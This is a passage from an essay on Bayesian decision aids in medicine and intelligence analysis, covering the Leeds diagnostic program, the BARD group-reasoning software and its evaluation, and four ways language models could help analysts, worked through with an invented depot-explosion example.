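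Part of the problem was that the desktop version took about five minutes per patient, which Hasman considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. A different Bayesian program for abdominal pain took six minutes in 1982, and doctors used it for 15% of cases. By 1991 a personal computer version took two minutes, and a different group of doctors used it for 44% of cases.

Doctors also seldom felt they needed help. Hasman describes trainees who treated fractures and were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. A tool that people consult only when they feel unsure can't correct the mistakes they make confidently.

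Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer, although this estimate depends heavily on their assumptions.

These hospitals had likelihoods, a nearly complete list of diagnoses and a computer to do the arithmetic, so the usual technical obstacles don't explain why they gave up. Their experience looks more like the CIA's, where readers praised the Bayesian charts but did without them once the charts' sponsors left.

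Physicians rarely do such calculations themselves either. *Academic Calculations versus Clinical Judgments* (Reid, Lane and Feinstein, 1998) reports a telephone survey of a random sample of 300 practising physicians. Only 8 (3%) used Bayesian calculations to interpret tests, and 2 used likelihood ratios. When asked why not, 74% called the Bayesian method impractical, and 97% were unfamiliar with likelihood ratios and a related kind of accuracy graph. The survey relies on self-reports and is nearly thirty years old, but comparable counts are missing for analysts and reporters.

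Of the 174 doctors who said they used a test's sensitivity and specificity (how often it is right about people with the disease and people without it), 165 did so informally, without a formula. They judged the test by how often it had been right in patients whose condition later became clear. Reid and colleagues thought this direct method deserved study in its own right.

### Groups that draw their own networks

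Intelligence analysts seldom have records like those at Leeds, so they have to build the model themselves. IARPA, which had also funded the forecasting tournament, paid four university teams to develop software for this kind of reasoning under a programme called CREATE. One team built BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi). The Delphi method keeps group discussions anonymous so that confident or senior people don't dominate.

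*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) divides a group's work on a Bayesian network into six steps. Members first discuss the problem and identify the hypotheses and evidence. They choose the variables, draw arrows to show which variables influence others, and enter the probabilities. Then they test the network on particular scenarios and write a report, using a template and text that the software generates. At each step, members must publish their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. A facilitator can combine their work.

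A training problem shows what the network contributes. An Olympic swimmer's first drug test comes back positive. About 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test is positive for 95% of those who cheat and 2% of those who don't. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 47.5 and raises the probability that she cheated from 1% to 32%. A second positive result raises it to 96%. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking an approved medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%.

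The medicine reduces the combined likelihood ratio of the two tests from about 2,260 to about 96. People find this kind of revision difficult, but the software does it automatically once someone has drawn an arrow from the medicine to the test result. If nobody had thought of the medicine, the estimated probability that the swimmer had doped would have stayed at 96%, just below the 98% needed for a ban.

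### What the BARD experiment measured

In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), BARD's developers recruited 256 people, mainly through an Australian university, and randomly assigned them to use BARD in teams or work alone with Google's office software. There were 25 teams of six to nine people, and 58 people worked alone. The developers taught those working alone pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

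Over five weeks, the participants worked on three problems. One tested whether they could lower the probability of one cause after learning that another had occurred, as in the swimmer's case. Another tested whether they gave too much weight to two pieces of evidence that depended on each other. BARD teams outscored the individuals on all three, by 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. IARPA's ambitious final target for the programme had been 1.0.

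These differences are very large, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from the Bayesian network, because the experiment had no groups working without BARD. Markers gave a point for each correct answer and for each specific observation in the written justification, so a report could gain points just by being more complete. If each of five people has a 30% chance of mentioning a particular observation, a facilitator who combines their reports will have it 83% of the time, whatever software they use. BARD's template also reminded people what to include.

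The developers' earlier experiment partly answers this objection. Individuals using BARD outscored individuals using a word processor by 0.8 standard deviations, or by 1.4 when only the answers to explicit questions counted. The software therefore seems to help with reasoning as well as writing. The developers did not make this answers-only comparison for teams.

About half the participants in each condition dropped out. IARPA's independent test of the four CREATE systems lost so many volunteers that it ended early without useful data, so the best evidence for BARD comes from the people who built it. This evidence calls for some caution, because Liu and colleagues found that tools for abdominal pain looked considerably more accurate when their developers tested them.

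Like the four-tribes problem, the test problems gave people the probabilities they needed. *Individuals vs. BARD* compares the software to a calculator, which gives reliable answers if people enter the right numbers.

### What language models could add

A language model could take over much of the work in BARD's six steps. It could suggest hypotheses, draw a first network, fill in the probabilities and draft the report. It could do this in a few minutes, which would remove doctors' most common complaint about the Leeds program.

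The probabilities are the weakest part of this plan. Murphy's forecasting agent did worse when it applied Bayes' rule to a model's own ratings, and GPT-4o often assigned zero probability to evidence under one hypothesis. In a Bayesian network, a single zero can permanently rule out a true explanation, and an analyst might never notice it in a tidy diagram with forty probabilities.

A model can also help without supplying any numbers. IARPA's later REASON programme set out to build software that comments on an analyst's draft, pointing out evidence she has missed and weaknesses in her argument. This fits how analysts already work, since they write essays and colleagues review them.

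### Four designs and one explosion

An invented case shows how the choice of design affects the conclusion. A munitions depot explodes, and an analyst gives sabotage a 20% probability and an accident 80%. Three news sites then report that residents heard a drone beforehand. She thinks each report is three times as likely after sabotage as after an accident, but she doesn't know that all three sites took the story from a single social media post. She also has a note in her file that auditors were due at the depot the next morning. She has ignored it because she thinks the timing would be an equally unlikely coincidence whether the cause was sabotage or an accident.

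**The machine combines her likelihood ratios.** It multiplies her odds by 3 three times and reports an 87% probability of sabotage. This spares her the arithmetic and prevents her from revising too little, but she still has to supply the ratios, notice that the posts share a source and think of other explanations. Because of the shared source, the posts should count as one, which gives 43%. Without the machine, she would probably have revised too little and stopped at about 47%, closer to the correct answer. The 87% is also less reliable than it looks, since ratios of 2 instead of 3 would have given 67%.

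**The machine gives its own probability.** Suppose she has traced the reports to the single post and estimates 43%, and an AI forecaster then gives 70%. She no longer needs to estimate any likelihoods, and if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, she has a reason to listen. But she may not know what the 70% is based on. If the AI also started at 20% and has read everything she has, its forecast already includes the drone story, and she should move to about 70%. If she treats the forecast as separate evidence and combines it with her 43%, she will reach 88%. She could also wrongly ignore it, as confident doctors did. Her agency still has to decide who is responsible if the forecast proves wrong.

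**The machine argues for and against each hypothesis.** This makes her consider the accident seriously and gives her arguments she can quote, check and show to her manager. She still has to judge how much each argument should change her estimate. Language models can write a fluent case for almost anything, so two pages on each side may make a 5% possibility look like an even bet. Adding more hypotheses could make this worse, because of the unpacking effect seen with the four tribes. If one model argues both sides, she also doesn't get two independent opinions, and the model's initial leaning may bias both arguments.

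**The machine checks for shared origins and missing alternatives.** It compares the wording and timing of the three reports, finds the post, and lowers her estimate from 87% to 43%. It then suggests that officers might have blown up the depot to hide the theft of ammunition. She gives this explanation a prior of 2%, which she subtracts from the prior for an accident. The drone story is no more probable given a cover-up than given an accident, but the auditors' visit now matters. If a visit the next morning had a 50% probability given a cover-up and a 1% probability otherwise, the probability of a cover-up rises to 42%, while an accident falls to 33% and sabotage to 25%.

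This last design addresses dependence between sources and an incomplete list of explanations, two obstacles that the other designs mostly leave alone. She still has to estimate the likelihoods and combine them. The design can also mislead her when it finds nothing. Suppose there was a 50% chance before the check that the reports shared an origin, and the checker detects 80% of shared origins without ever raising a false alarm. If it finds no link, the chance of a shared origin is still 17%, which an analyst could easily treat as zero. A model that suggests alternative explanations may also overwhelm her with far-fetched ones, each needing a prior and another look through the file.

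The designs can work together, and the order probably matters. A source check is most useful before anyone multiplies, and an outside forecast is most informative after the analyst has written down her own. Some of the resulting advice rests on trials, but much of it is inference:

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record the evidence on a standard form first | Tested in hospitals, where diagnoses improved |
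| Use counted frequencies as likelihoods where they exist | Tested at Leeds, where clinicians' estimates did worse |
| Let software combine probabilities that people already have | Tested with BARD, on invented problems |
| Make the tool quick to use | Partly tested: a faster program got more use, but from different doctors |
| Measure accuracy again in each new place and as years pass | Inferred from the Leeds program's decline elsewhere |
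| Write down an estimate before seeing the machine's | Inferred: BARD has a similar rule for colleagues' work, but its developers did not test the rule separately |
| Check for shared sources and missing explanations before calculating | Inferred from how much these errors change the answer |
| Show how the result changes under different assumptions | Inferred |

A trial could compare all four designs fairly cheaply. Researchers could give analysts files about real past events that they are unlikely to recognise, some with copied reports planted in them and some with the true explanation left off the list. They would randomly assign each analyst to one of the designs or to ordinary software, and record the analyst's probabilities before and after the advice. The machine's advice should be deliberately wrong in some files, because average accuracy alone can't show whether analysts reject bad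 advice or follow all advice. The trial should also run for at least a year, because use may decline over time, as it did at one hospital where doctors used the Leeds program for most of their cases before they lost interest.
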